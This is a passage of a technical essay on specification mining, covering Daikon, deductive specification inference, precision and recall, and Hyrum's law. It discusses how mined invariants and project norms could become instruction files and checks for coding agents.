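# Mining a Project's Invariants to Produce Rules for Coding Agents

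## Coding agents, their rules, and what specification mining is

Specification mining is the automatic inference of rules about a program from evidence such as its test runs, source code and history. Researchers developed it around 2000, mainly to give bug-finding tools something to check. It may now also be useful for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's files and their recorded history), edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. It can complete the task, pass every test, and still break something the project's maintainers rely on.

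*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two patches of this kind. One was for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. The agent, running the model Qwen 3.5 Flash, had to give Jinja's `groupby` filter an option to ignore letter case. It changed the code, wrote tests for the synchronous and asynchronous versions, and updated the function's documentation, including a note on the version in which the behaviour changed. The patch passed all 171 functional checks. But the agent did not write the changelog entry (in `CHANGES.rst`) that Jinja's contribution guide requires. The task description had not mentioned the changelog.

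The other patch was for Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models process. Tiktoken passes text to an encoder written in Rust, which rejects strings containing surrogates, code values that belong in pairs in UTF-16 and count as malformed text elsewhere. The existing Python function catches the error, repairs the string by way of UTF-16 and tries again, and a comment in the source explains why. The agent, this time running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to add a way of encoding text in chunks. Its instructions were to keep the repair step on the old path, and it did, but it left the step out of the new path, and the patch passed all 18 functional checks.

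The changelog rule was in a file that the agent could have opened. The Tiktoken rule was in no guide, and the evidence for it was an error handler and a comment. A maintainer who foresaw that these rules would matter could have written both down for the agent in a minute. Whether software can find such rules instead depends on how often the rules it finds are right, how many it misses, and whether agents do better work with them. Agents do seem to need the help. Without extra guidance, as He and colleagues report, DeepSeek passed the functional tests on 59.5% of 121 tasks, but passed both the tests and every applicable check of project rules on only 3.3%.

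### How projects instruct agents now

The most common way to give a coding agent rules is to write them in a text file. The most widely used format is AGENTS.md, which its website describes as "a README for agents". It is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. A large project can have several of these files, and the one closest to the code being edited takes precedence, though an explicit request from the user overrides them all. CLAUDE.md is the equivalent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which began reading AGENTS.md as well in September 2026.

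Good entries record what an agent would otherwise get wrong. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, cites an instruction in Kubo's file to run `make build` instead of the usual `go build`, because the project's Makefile supplies linker flags that the build needs. An experienced Go programmer could easily run `go build` by mistake. The file for Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, defines three layers of packages and forbids lower layers from depending on higher ones.

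All of this is advice. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration". Projects also have older tools that can enforce rules. A linter scans source code for forbidden patterns without running it. A formatter fixes the code's layout. Tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. A continuous-integration server can run all of these on every proposed change and reject the change if any of them fails. Here, *guardrail* means anything that steers or stops an agent's change, whether written advice, a warning or a check that blocks. Kearns recommends moving a rule out of prose whenever a tool can enforce it reliably, but somebody has to know the rule before putting it in either form.

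The best figures on how many projects write instructions for coding agents come from Zarzycki (2026), *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of 22,854 GitHub repositories taken on October 16, 2026. Each repository had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), was recently active, and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their top directory. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects, and by language it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

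In repositories that have these files, 98.2% of instruction sets contain at least one rule, and the median set has 818 words. The table shows the share of these repositories that have rules on each topic.

| Subject area | At least one rule | Any statement at all |
|---|---|---|
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Build, environment and delivery | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| Agent workflow and conduct | 67.3% | 68.5% |
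| Documentation | 61.7% | 77.3% |
| Testing | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| Version control and collaboration | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| Project knowledge | 54.3% | 86.2% |
| Technical domains | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| Agent tooling | 22.6% | 29.1% |

These percentages are rough. Language models sorted the statements into subject areas, and when Zarzycki sorted 60 of them by hand, the choices matched less than half the time. Zarzycki and the models did agree on whether a statement was a rule or a description 82–83% of the time.

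Instruction files cover more specific subjects less consistently. The most common of these subjects, checking the work before declaring it done, appears as a rule in 49.7% of repositories with instruction files. An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,303 files and found instructions on security in only 14.8% of them and on performance in 14.5%. Zarzycki applied the same categories to the newer and more popular projects in the census and estimated 28% for security and 15% for performance. Both studies counted only what projects wrote down, so a rule like Tiktoken's could be missing from every one of these files without affecting the figures.

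Most directives (74.0%) give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of theirs, so an agent that meets an unusual case has little basis for deciding whether the rule applies. Instruction files are also not always fully hand-written. Claude Code's `/init` command drafts one from the code, and 15.8% of instruction sets carry the signature of this or a similar generator. A third have that signature, shared text, a block inserted by a tool, or a file whose first commit bears an AI's mark. Studies disagree on whether instruction files help agents at all, so it would be useful to know how many of the drafted rules are right. A drafted file does not include that number, which papers on specification mining usually try to give for the rules they mine.

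### Invariants and specifications

An *invariant* is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. A *precondition* must hold when a procedure starts, and a *postcondition* must hold when it finishes. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) illustrates these with a small textbook program that adds up an array `b` of length `n` and stores the total in `s`. The textbook's precondition is that `n` is at least zero, and its postcondition is that `s` equals the sum of the elements of `b`. The loop invariant is that, at the start of each pass, `s` equals the sum of the elements visited so far.

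Ernst and colleagues ran this program on 100 random arrays and gave the recorded values to their tool, Daikon. Daikon tests a long list of possible conditions and keeps those that no run contradicts. It recovered all the textbook's conditions, and also found that `n` is the length of `b`, which the program depends on but the textbook's author had left out. It also reported that `n` always lies between 7 and 13, but this reflected the lengths of the random arrays, not a property of the program. When the researchers drew the array lengths from a wider distribution, the condition disappeared. Daikon's output therefore consists of *likely invariants*, which are conditions that held in every observed run but may fail in others.

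A *specification* states what a program must do, as opposed to what it happens to do. Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, use the word more loosely for any precise mathematical description of a program's behaviour, regardless of who wrote it or why, and they invite readers who object to substitute "description of program behavior". The descriptions their tool generates are of actual behaviour, which may differ from what the programmer intended. The strict sense is safer for an agent's rules, because a rule that merely describes the current code would forbid fixing its bugs. *Specification mining* automatically infers *candidate* specifications, which are properties that nobody has yet shown to be requirements.

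Many of the requirements and conventions that maintainers care about apply to the change rather than the running program, as with Jinja's changelog. He and colleagues call these *norms*, a term that also covers rules about behaviour like Tiktoken's. They write a norm as (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*): the rule, its scope in the repository, the condition under which it applies, and any exception. For example, in "For new tests, use pytest", the rule is to use pytest, a Python testing tool. The scope is the directory of tests, the condition is that the agent is adding a test, and there is no exception. If a miner left out the condition, the norm would require agents to convert every old test in the project.

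Miners can draw on several sources. Test runs show which values and sequences of calls occur. The current code shows which patterns its programmers repeat. Commits, the recorded changes to a project, show what programmers changed together and what they later fixed. Review threads contain objections to proposed changes, often with reasons. Documentation states some rules explicitly, though it may be out of date.

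### Where specification mining came from

Daikon, first presented in 1999, was intended to protect programmers from making changes that "inadvertently violate assumptions" on which a program's correct behaviour depends. Ernst and colleagues observed that existing programs almost never state those assumptions. A coding agent new to a repository is in much the same position as the human programmers they had in mind.

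The term "specification mining" comes from *Mining Specifications*, a 2002 paper by Ammons, Bodík and Larus about learning the order in which programs must call a library's functions. Their example is a server that has to create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept connections, serve each one, and close the socket. The program has a bug where an early `return` inside the loop leaves the socket open. Most recorded runs don't reach that `return`, so they show the correct order. A miner can learn the order from them as a state machine, a diagram of which call may follow which. A checking tool can then search every path through the program and find the faulty one.

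This works only if most of the recorded behaviour is correct. The researchers state this assumption on their project page, *Specification Mining*: "Common behavior is correct behavior." They needed some such assumption because the general problem has no solution. Any finite set of correct runs fits a narrow rule that permits exactly those runs, but it fits many broader rules equally well, so the runs alone can't determine which rule to choose. Ammons and colleagues took this argument from a theorem about learning languages from examples. To get around the problem, they weighted each step by how often it occurs, discarded the rare steps, and let a person inspect the result. Frequency is a reasonable guide to the use of sockets, which thousands of programs handle in the same way, but a much weaker guide to a rule that a project has had only a few occasions to follow.

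### Precision and recall

Since miners guess, the first thing to ask of any miner is how often it guesses right. The standard measures are:

precision = correct rules reported ÷ all rules reported

recall = correct rules reported ÷ all correct rules there were to find

In a small example from Nimmer and Ernst, Daikon reports six invariants, and a checking program can prove four of them. The checker also needs one invariant that Daikon missed, so a person has to add it. Precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80.

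Both numbers depend on what counts as correct. In this example, a rule is correct if the checker can prove that the code obeys it, but as Nimmer and Ernst point out, no checker can determine whether the code does what its programmer intended. Recall also requires a complete list of the true rules, which a project that needs a miner is unlikely to have, so researchers use substitutes. He and colleagues compiled 160 reference norms for their six repositories, with help from language models, and measured recall as the share of those norms that a method recovers.

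Precision can be measured over rules or over violations. Precision over rules is the share of reported rules that are correct. Precision over violations is the share of warnings that are correct once somebody has turned the rules into checks and run them on code. The two can differ widely. Suppose a miner reports one correct rule, which flags two real faults, and one wrong rule, which flags 98 places with no fault. Precision over rules is 50%, but precision over violations is 2%. Even a correct rule can produce false warnings if the check overlooks an exception.

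Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, count rules and violations separately. Their miner looks for rules of the form "a call to *a* must be followed by a call to *b*", and they tried it on 866,000 lines of Java. In its normal setting it reported 156 candidates, of which they judged 49 valid, a precision over rules of 31%. Those 49 rules flagged violations in 740 places, counting each method once per rule. Precision over violations can't be calculated from the 740 alone, because it leaves out whatever the 107 false candidates would have flagged. Precision over rules suits a list of written advice, but precision over violations matters more for a check that blocks changes, because one wrong rule about a heavily used function can stop many good patches.

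Specification-mining papers use "false positive rate" differently from statisticians. When Le Goues and Weimer write that earlier miners had "false positive rates" of 90–99%, they mean that 90 to 99 of every 100 reported candidates were wrong. That is one minus precision, and *false-positive share* would be a clearer name for it. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of all false possibilities that a method wrongly accepts. A program with 1,000 functions has a million ordered pairs of calls, nearly all of them unrelated. If a miner reported 100 pairs and 90 were wrong, its false positive rate would be about 0.009% in the statistical sense and 90% in Le Goues and Weimer's sense.

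## When an observed regularity is a rule that must be kept

A miner can observe that a property has always held. An agent's rule has to state that the property must go on holding, which is a much stronger claim. Getting from the observation to the rule takes five premises:

1. The property held in everything the miner examined. Miners can check this directly, though many that learn from source code tolerate some exceptions, since the code may contain mistakes.
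2. It also holds in the runs and code that the miner did not examine. Daikon's finding that array lengths lie between 7 and 13 failed at this point.
3. Something depends on it. Two calls may always occur in the same order only because a programmer happened to type them that way.
4. The project intends to go on supporting whatever depends on it. Code can come to rely on an accident, or even on a bug that the maintainers want to remove.
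5. The requirement covers the change in hand. A rule may be right for one directory and wrong for the next, or a later decision may have replaced it.

Generalising to unseen runs is already hard. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) compares Daikon with a newer tool, Oca, which proposes its conditions differently. The researchers took 50 invariants from each tool and hid which tool had produced each one before the review. The review found that 38 of Daikon's invariants did not hold in every possible run, compared with 9 of Oca's. The sample is small and comes from 19 methods, but it suggests that much of what Daikon reports is not even true of the program. More varied test runs would expose some of these errors, but they would do little to establish the last three premises, because runs show what a program does and those premises are largely about what people need from it.

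### Three definitions of a true rule

Researchers who measure a miner's precision have to decide what counts as a true rule, and they have not all decided alike.

Le Goues and Weimer (2012), in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, call a candidate specification true if every run that violates it contains an error, and false if a correct run can violate it. They give an example of each from Ptolemy II, an open-source modelling program written in Java. Code that calls `getReadAccess` must always call `doneReading` later, so that candidate is true. The candidate pairing `isConstant` with `isEvaluated` is false, because code may call `isConstant` and never call `isEvaluated`. An earlier miner had ranked these two candidates close together in a list of 655. Le Goues and Weimer classified candidates like these by reading the source code of both methods, the comments, the places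 that kept or broke the pairing, and the documentation, so what counts as an error depends on the judgment of an informed reader.

*Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) defines a true specification as one that is necessary for the program's correctness. This is logically almost the same as Le Goues and Weimer's definition, since "every violation is an error" and "no correct run violates it" are equivalent. But Le Goues and Weimer have a person judge whether a program could legitimately break the rule, while Gabel and Su use one particular program's tests to check whether that program could.

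*Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms* (Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) defines a norm as a behaviour that a community expects of its members, approving when they comply and disapproving when they do not. It defines a convention as a common expectation that may carry no penalty. A paper by He and colleagues uses "norm" more broadly and labels each one as required, recommended or observed. An observed norm is a pattern that the source code supports but no document requires. By Dam and colleagues' standard, it is not yet a norm, because nobody has been seen objecting to a violation, and an agent that treated it as binding would be going beyond the evidence.

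Written conventions can also lack force. Dam and colleagues checked three Java projects against 15 coding conventions, some from the official Java guide and some that had spread informally. They counted 16,172 violations in the text editor JEdit, 10,004 in the design tool ArgoUML and 147,268 in the application server Glassfish, where 84,960 were violations of the 80-character limit on line length. Conversely, some rules that do have force leave no trace in the code. Python's developers agreed on their mailing list that nobody should discuss a security problem in public until an official channel has announced the fix. A miner could not find that rule in Python's code or test runs.

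The table applies the three definitions to five awkward cases.

| Candidate rule | Is every violation an error? | Does this program need it? | Do contributors expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `hasNext`, call `next` | No | Depends on the program | Not normally |
| Call `List.size` before `List.get` | No | Depends on the program | Only if the project insists on bounds checks |
| Call `setArchive` before `setSymbolicLink` | No | No | No |
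| Add a changelog entry | Not applicable, as no run can violate it | No | Yes, in Jinja |
| Keep the accidental order of a hash table | No, if the documentation disclaims it | Yes, if its users count as part of it | Only if the maintainers promise it |

In Java, `hasNext` reports whether a collection has any elements left to visit, and `next` fetches one. Most code uses them together, so a miner that counts co-occurrences will readily pair them. Le Goues and Weimer reject the pairing because a program may call `hasNext` just to check whether anything is left. But a program where every `hasNext` controls a loop does need the pairing, because leaving out `next` would make the loop run forever.

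The rule about lists is similar. It requires code to call `List.size`, which returns a list's length, before `List.get`, which fetches an element by position, to guard against reading past the end. Gabel and Su consider the rule "arguably false" because much code doesn't need the check, but they add that it would be true for a project in which every list could be empty. A rule that is true for one project suits a coding agent, which usually works in one project at a time. But the agent's next task may be the first to need an exception, for example because it builds a list of three elements and then reads the first.

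Jinja explicitly requires a changelog entry but works equally well without one, so researchers who scored a miner by whether the program runs correctly would count that requirement as a false positive. Precision figures from studies that use different definitions are therefore not comparable, even when both describe "correct rules".

The strictest standard, that every violation is an error, is also hard to meet in practice. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues (2019) checked 182 hand-written rules and 17 mined rules while running the tests of 200 open-source projects. Other researchers had written the 182 rules from the documentation of Java's standard library. Of the violations the team inspected, about 83% of those for hand-written rules and 98% of those for mined rules were false alarms. The team sent 95 suspected bugs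 to the projects' developers, who accepted or fixed 76, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the rest. Some of the false alarms were harmless breaches, such as misusing `close` on an output stream whose `close` method does nothing. One cause may be that the people who wrote the rules formalised sentences containing "should" and "it is better to" as well as "must", so that checks built from recommendations report every departure as a fault.

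### Behaviour that users come to depend on

The hash table is the most troublesome of the five cases. It stores items at positions calculated from their contents, so a program that loops through it gets them in a meaningless order. The documentation of Java's `HashMap` states that this order is not guaranteed. In practice, it stayed the same for years at a time and changed only with some major versions of Java.

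*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), by the engineer eaftan, describes how this affects a company that upgrades Java across one large shared codebase. Thousands of places in the code may depend on the old order, nearly all by accident. Some tests check that a method returns its results in a certain order when any order would be correct. Others pass only if another test has already set something up. That test had always run first because the testing framework, JUnit, happened to run tests in a stable order.

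Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright of Google. *Software Engineering at Google* states that with enough users of an interface, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Here, something depends on the order, but the project never promised to keep it. A miner would find what looks like excellent evidence for a rule, because the order holds in every run and changing it makes tests fail, and only the documentation shows that no such promise was made.

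Maintainers have resolved such cases in opposite ways. When Java 7 changed the order, JUnit's developers specified a test order that matched Java 6, which turned an accidental behaviour into a requirement. Engineers at eaftan's company instead modified Java to shuffle the order on each run, so that code could no longer depend on a fixed order, and filed bugs against the teams whose tests broke. Python and Go already did similar shuffling. But code can also depend on the shuffling itself. Google's handbook mentions code that uses the shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

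A written disclaimer does little to stop code from depending on behaviour that may change. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes GoodFastHash, a faster hash function whose developers stated in a comment that they might change its algorithm from time to time. Code came to rely on its behaviour anyway, including production systems that used its output as stable keys for cached data, and this delayed improvements to the function.

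The law is about interfaces with very many users, and most changes affect only some of those users. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) examined 21 C libraries and 3,061 programs that use them. For most of the libraries, the average program used less than 40% of the interface. Changing a randomly chosen function in such a library would therefore reach, on average, fewer than 40% of the library's users. But the study counted which functions programs use, not which quirks of those functions they rely on, so it can't show that a particular quirk is safe to change.

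If a miner finds a regularity of this kind, it is accurate to tell an agent that users may rely on it but the project does not guarantee it. An instruction to "preserve this order" would make the accidental order a requirement, though nobody decided it should be one.

### Breaking a rule to see whether it matters

Gabel and Su's definition has one great practical advantage, which is that a machine can test it, at least approximately. If a property is necessary for correctness, then breaking it should break the program. They call their method *deductive specification inference*, because it relies on experiments instead of on counting how often a pattern occurs. Their tool handles rules about the order of method calls on a single Java object. For a candidate such as "call `foo` before `bar`", it works as follows:

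1. It runs the program's tests twice, once unchanged and once while recording the relevant calls. This confirms that the tests use both methods, that the program obeys the candidate, and that it behaves consistently enough for an experiment.
2. It looks for the smallest change that would violate the candidate. Deleting every call to `foo`, or postponing them all until the program exits, could make tests fail for unrelated reasons. So the tool searches the recording for a call that it can delay by as few steps as possible.
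3. It delays that call. When the program reaches `foo`, the tool stores the call with its arguments, lets the program continue, and carries out the stored call after `bar`. If the program needs a result from `foo` in the meantime, the tool supplies a nearby variable of the right type or a default value.
4. It runs the tests on the altered program. If they all pass, the program breaks the candidate and still appears to be correct, so the candidate is probably false. If they fail, that is evidence for the candidate, but not proof.

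The tests can be the project's own. The tool can also run the original program on random inputs, record the outputs, and check whether the altered program produces the same ones. In that case "correct" means "behaves as it did before", so a candidate that preserves an existing bug could be mistaken for a necessary rule.

Four of Gabel and Su's examples show the range of outcomes. When the tool delayed `reset` until after `execute` in a class called `CompilerTest`, the program crashed early, because `reset` prepares for `execute`. When it swapped `setArchive` and `setSymbolicLink`, which set two unrelated attributes of a file, all tests passed. Swapping two methods that restore a saved workspace also made no difference, which was more surprising because their side effects overlap in many ways. When the tool delayed `loadThis` until after `invokeConstructor` in a class that generates Java bytecode,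 the class produced invalid bytecode without crashing, and a test failed much later.

For the main study, Gabel and Su used ten programs from DaCapo, a collection of widely used Java applications that had mainly been used to measure performance. They took an existing miner, switched off the filters that normally discard unlikely candidates, and had it report every pair of calls that seemed to follow a fixed order. The tool then evaluated all 7,848 candidates.

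| What happened in the experiments | Candidates | Share | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool found no way to violate the candidate | 963 | 12.3% | Likely not a rule |
| The program failed before reaching the second call | 1,845 | 23.5% | Likely not a rule |
| The tool violated the candidate and all tests passed | 4,303 | 54.8% | Likely not a rule |
| The second call crashed | 154 | 2.0% | Likely a rule |
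| The delayed first call crashed | 107 | 1.4% | Likely a rule |
| Both calls finished, but tests failed afterwards | 476 | 6.1% | Likely a rule |

In all, the tool judged 737 candidates, or 9.4%, to be likely true. The filters were off, so this figure is not the precision of a finished miner. But the programs obeyed every candidate throughout their tests, which shows that observing a regularity is weak evidence for a rule. Frequency was also a poor guide, because the experiments overturned many candidates that the programs exercised often as well as many that they exercised rarely.

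The 9.4% is also somewhat too low. For 1,845 candidates, the program failed before reaching the second call, so the order was never really tested, and Gabel and Su describe their negative verdict on these as weak. Sometimes the program's own check enforced the order, which suggests that the rule is real and needs no further guarding. Sometimes the real rule concerned a call in between. If `a`, `b` and `c` always occur in sequence and `b` needs `a`, then delaying `a` past `c` crashes the program at `b`, before the tool can test whether `c` needs `a`. Excluding these cases and the candidates the tool could not violate leaves 5,040. The tests passed for 85% of them and failed for 15%.

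The largest group of likely rules, the 476 where tests failed only afterwards, is the most relevant to coding agents. In the search library Lucene, committing changes to an index after closing it corrupts the index without an immediate error. In the database H2, reading the password hash from a connection object before its setup is complete returns a wrong value. An agent that made either mistake would see a failure far from its cause, if it saw one at all.

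However, the tool confirms a rule only when existing tests fail without it, and an agent that ran those tests would see the failure anyway. A confirmed rule is still useful because it states the cause and can apply to new code that the existing tests don't cover. But the method can't confirm a rule that no test checks, and those are the rules agents are most likely to break unnoticed.

Gabel and Su acknowledge that weak tests lead their tool to reject true rules, because the tests don't detect the damage from breaking a rule. To see how often this happened, they studied the source code by hand for 25 of the 4,303 candidates that had passed all tests. All 25 orderings appeared to be coincidental. That is encouraging, but a sample of 25 with no errors is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, or nearly 500 true rules rejected.

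The tool can make the opposite error when a program's usage is narrow. If a program always checks a list's size before reading from it, every experiment may fail, and the tool will confirm a rule that other code could ignore. Delaying a call can also disturb something unrelated to the rule and make the tests fail for the wrong reason. The method is slow because each candidate needs several runs of a test suite. Most candidates took less than two minutes, but the whole study used two weeks of processor time. The work divides easily among many machines, so processor time is probably a smaller obstacle today than the quality of the tests.

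Having coding agents write better tests is a limited remedy, because the checks they write are often wrong. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four agents could write checks from a specification in ordinary language. Over 291 tasks, the agents' checks missed a faulty implementation in 18% to 35% of cases, depending on the agent, and rejected a correct one in 15% to 27%. The agents avoided both errors in only 45% to 63% of tasks. If Gabel and Su's tool used checks like these, it would discard true rules when the checks missed faults and confirm false ones when they raised false alarms. The agents also started from a written specification, which a project that needs a miner generally doesn't have.

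### Three kinds of wrong rule

Studies often group all bad candidate rules together. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) report in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* that about a third of the conditions their tool inferred were "either incorrect or irrelevant". Incorrect conditions, irrelevant conditions and conditions with the wrong scope each need a different fix.

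A *false property* is one that a correct program can break, like the fixed array lengths or the order of `setArchive` and `setSymbolicLink`. The tool can identify false properties by looking for counterexamples. More varied inputs may produce one, and if the current code always satisfies the property, the tool can deliberately violate it, as Gabel and Su did.

A *true but unimportant property* has no counterexample, so further testing is wasted on it. Suppose a method `getResult` consists of a single line that calls `compute`. The two calls always occur in sequence, so a miner may report this as a rule, but a programmer could hardly break it without rewriting the method. Many of the 963 candidates that Gabel and Su's tool could not violate were of this kind, including the "rule" that a program must construct an object before calling its methods, which Java already guarantees. Gabel and Su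 propose dropping any candidate that nobody could sensibly violate. This is a good first filter for an agent's instructions too, where each pointless rule takes up space and attention. It won't remove every trivial rule, because some are easy to break without doing any harm.

A *true property with the wrong scope* has counterexamples but is still useful once its scope is narrowed. He and colleagues describe a case from Jinja, whose filters are functions that templates apply to data. Several filters return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty sequence, which suggests that every filter reducing a sequence to a single value should do so. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` fit this rule. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. An agent that enforced the broad rule would break both. These counterexamples show that the rule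 should cover only filters that select one of the elements they receive. Their system allows a candidate one such revision during inference and then checks it again.

A rule's scope can also be too narrow. No counterexample will reveal this, because the rule is true everywhere it applies. A rule about Tiktoken's repair step that covered only the old encoding path would be correct but would miss the new one. To catch this, a miner has to work out why the rule holds and then search for other code where the same reason applies.

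When measuring precision, He and colleagues count a norm as wrong if any part of it is inaccurate, so a sound rule with a slightly wrong scope counts the same as an invented one. This is reasonable for a check that blocks changes, since either error can stop a good patch, but it is harsh for written advice, because an agent may still learn something useful from a rule whose scope is slightly wrong.

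## Conditions on values, inferred from test runs and by language models

The simplest properties to mine are conditions on the values of variables, such as "the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount withdrawn". A program can check a condition like this every time it runs, so a true one can go straight into a test or a guardrail. Daikon infers such conditions only from the values that occur in test runs, so many of them are too narrow. Language models can now write them from the code, its documentation or both. They tend to err in the opposite direction, often producing conditions that are true but too weak to catch many faults.

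### How Daikon works

Ernst and colleagues set out the method in 2001, and Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a later version. It has four steps:

1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of the variables in scope each time a function starts or finishes. One such set of values is a *sample*.
2. It fills in a fixed list of templates with those variables. Examples are "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x ≤ y", "z = ax + by + c" and "the list is sorted". The 2007 version has 75 templates, and also applies them to 25 kinds of derived expression, such as the length of a list.
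3. It compares each candidate with the samples in turn and drops the candidate for good at the first sample that contradicts it.
4. It removes candidates that could easily have survived by chance, and those that follow logically from others.

Most candidates fail within a few samples, so checking them takes little computation. The running time still grows with the square of the number of variables in scope, and people analyzing large programs often have to limit Daikon to one part of the code.

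As an example, take a bank account with a `withdraw` function. It refuses any request larger than the balance. Otherwise it subtracts the amount and returns true. Suppose the tests make five calls:

| Call | Balance before | Amount | Balance after | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 400 | true |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 250 | true |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 600 | true |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 20 | true |
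| 5 | 80 | 200 | 80 | false |

After the first call, "the amount is always 100" and "the new balance is always 400" both hold. The second call eliminates them. "The new balance is larger than the amount" holds for the first three calls and fails on the fourth, which leaves 20 in the account after a withdrawal of 100.

The useful condition comes from the template z = ax + by + c, where z is the new balance, x is the old balance and y is the amount. Daikon needs three calls to work out the three unknown coefficients. Calls 1 to 3 give a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, or "new balance = old balance − amount". These calls do not test the template, because some choice of coefficients would fit almost any three calls. Call 4 is the first test, and the condition holds, since 120 − 100 = 20. Call 5, a refused request, would break the condition, but Daikon can analyse each `return` statement separately, so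 this call does not affect what it infers about successful requests. If a coding agent later added a fee to the same subtraction, it would violate the condition, and the change would probably be worth reporting.

Daikon would also find that the amount is always 50, 100 or 200. This is true of all five calls, but only because the person who wrote the tests chose round numbers. Daikon would likewise find that the balance is never zero afterwards, because no test empties an account. If a project enforced that second condition, customers could not withdraw all their money.

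### Ruling out coincidence

The fourth step is meant to remove conditions like "never zero". Suppose a variable x can take r values, one of which is zero, and all are equally likely. The chance that one sample misses zero is 1 − 1/r. The chance that s independent samples all miss it is

(1 − 1/r)^s

Daikon reports "x is never 0" only if this number is below a limit that the user sets. Ernst and colleagues used 1% in their 2001 experiments. For r = 100, the number of samples has to satisfy

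0.99^s < 0.01, so s > ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

and Daikon therefore needs 459 samples. After five samples the chance of missing zero by luck is still 95%, and after 100 it is 37%. The five calls to `withdraw` come nowhere near enough, so this filter would remove the "never zero" condition.

A 1% limit is loose when a tool examines very many candidates, because it could let through up to 10,000 out of a million coincidences. The researchers recommend a much smaller value for real use. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would raise the requirement in this example to 917 samples.

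This probability is the chance of seeing such a pattern if the values were random, and Ernst and colleagues warn against reading it as the chance that the condition is wrong. Programmers do not choose test values at random. If nobody thought of testing a withdrawal that empties the account, 10,000 calls can miss zero just as five did, and the condition will easily pass the filter.

Repeated samples can also cause the filter to let through conditions that have too little evidence. In the array-summing program, Daikon recorded the same array at the start of the function and on every pass through the loop. It had too few samples at the start to report bounds on the array's elements, but it reported them at the loop because it counted the unchanged values again on each pass. The researchers later changed Daikon to count a value only once each time the program sets it.

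### The older record on accuracy

Published precision figures for Daikon range from under 30% to over 95%. The studies use different programs and tests, and also define a correct condition differently.

The highest figures come from Nimmer and Ernst, who passed Daikon's output to ESC/Java, a tool that tries to prove properties of Java code without running it. A condition counted as true if it held for the existing code. In Ernst and colleagues' summary, ESC/Java could prove over 95% of the reported conditions, and Daikon had found over 90% of the conditions that the proofs needed. Most of the unproved conditions were due to limits of the prover. In a separate experiment, people did significantly better at a verification task when they had Daikon's output.

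Results are much worse when inferred conditions are judged against what the program should do. For *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference* (2017), Chircop, Colombo and Micallef built a 1,549-line banking system, wrote tests for it, and specified by hand what every method should accept and do. They ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests and compared its output with the hand-written specification. The table shows four of these combinations.

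| Tests | Number of tests | Branches covered | Precision over rules | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, valid requests only | 37 | 11.4% | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| All unit tests | 46 | 16.9% | 31.8% | 52.5% |
| Integration tests, valid requests only | 50 | 61.4% | 29.6% | 93.1% |
| All tests | 140 | 90.4% | 27.7% | 97.9% |

Better test coverage doubled Daikon's recall but did not improve its precision. With the full set of tests, Daikon reported 898 conditions that matched the specification and 2,340 incorrect ones. For each newly covered method, it seems to have reported both real conditions and ones that held only by coincidence in the test data.

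Some of these accidents resemble the one in the `withdraw` example. From a test with fixed inputs, Daikon inferred that a deposit must be at least 35. Elsewhere it inferred that an amount was always 200, 100 or 50. Chircop and colleagues counted "at least 35" as incorrect because the true requirement was "at least zero", so a condition that reflected a real requirement still counted as an error. That is the right way to score a condition used as a blocking check, because this one would reject a valid deposit of 20.

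The recall of 97.9% also overstates Daikon's success. It gives every property equal weight, and some of those that Daikon missed described the system's main functions. One was the rule that a withdrawal request should succeed only if the user is valid, the session is open, the account exists and is open, the amount is positive, and there is enough money. Daikon's templates relate at most three variables, so they cannot express this rule. They can express that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited, but Daikon never reported this because the test values were not varied enough. Daikon also found some correct conditions that the team had not thought to write down. When the researchers added these to the specification, precision with all the tests rose slightly to 29.0%, while recall fell to 77.7%.

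Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer measured recall against conditions that programmers had written into their own code. According to Chircop and colleagues, the inferred conditions covered 59% of these when the test suite was large. Those studies date from 2009 and 2017, but precision was similar in the 2026 blind review of Daikon and Oca.

More varied inputs would help. Chircop and colleagues recommend calling each function many times with different values instead of repeating a few fixed ones. A wrong condition can also reveal a missing test. In Ernst and colleagues' example of a small stack class, Daikon inferred that the stack never contains a null element. The class allows nulls, but no test had pushed one.

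### Can people pick out the right conditions?

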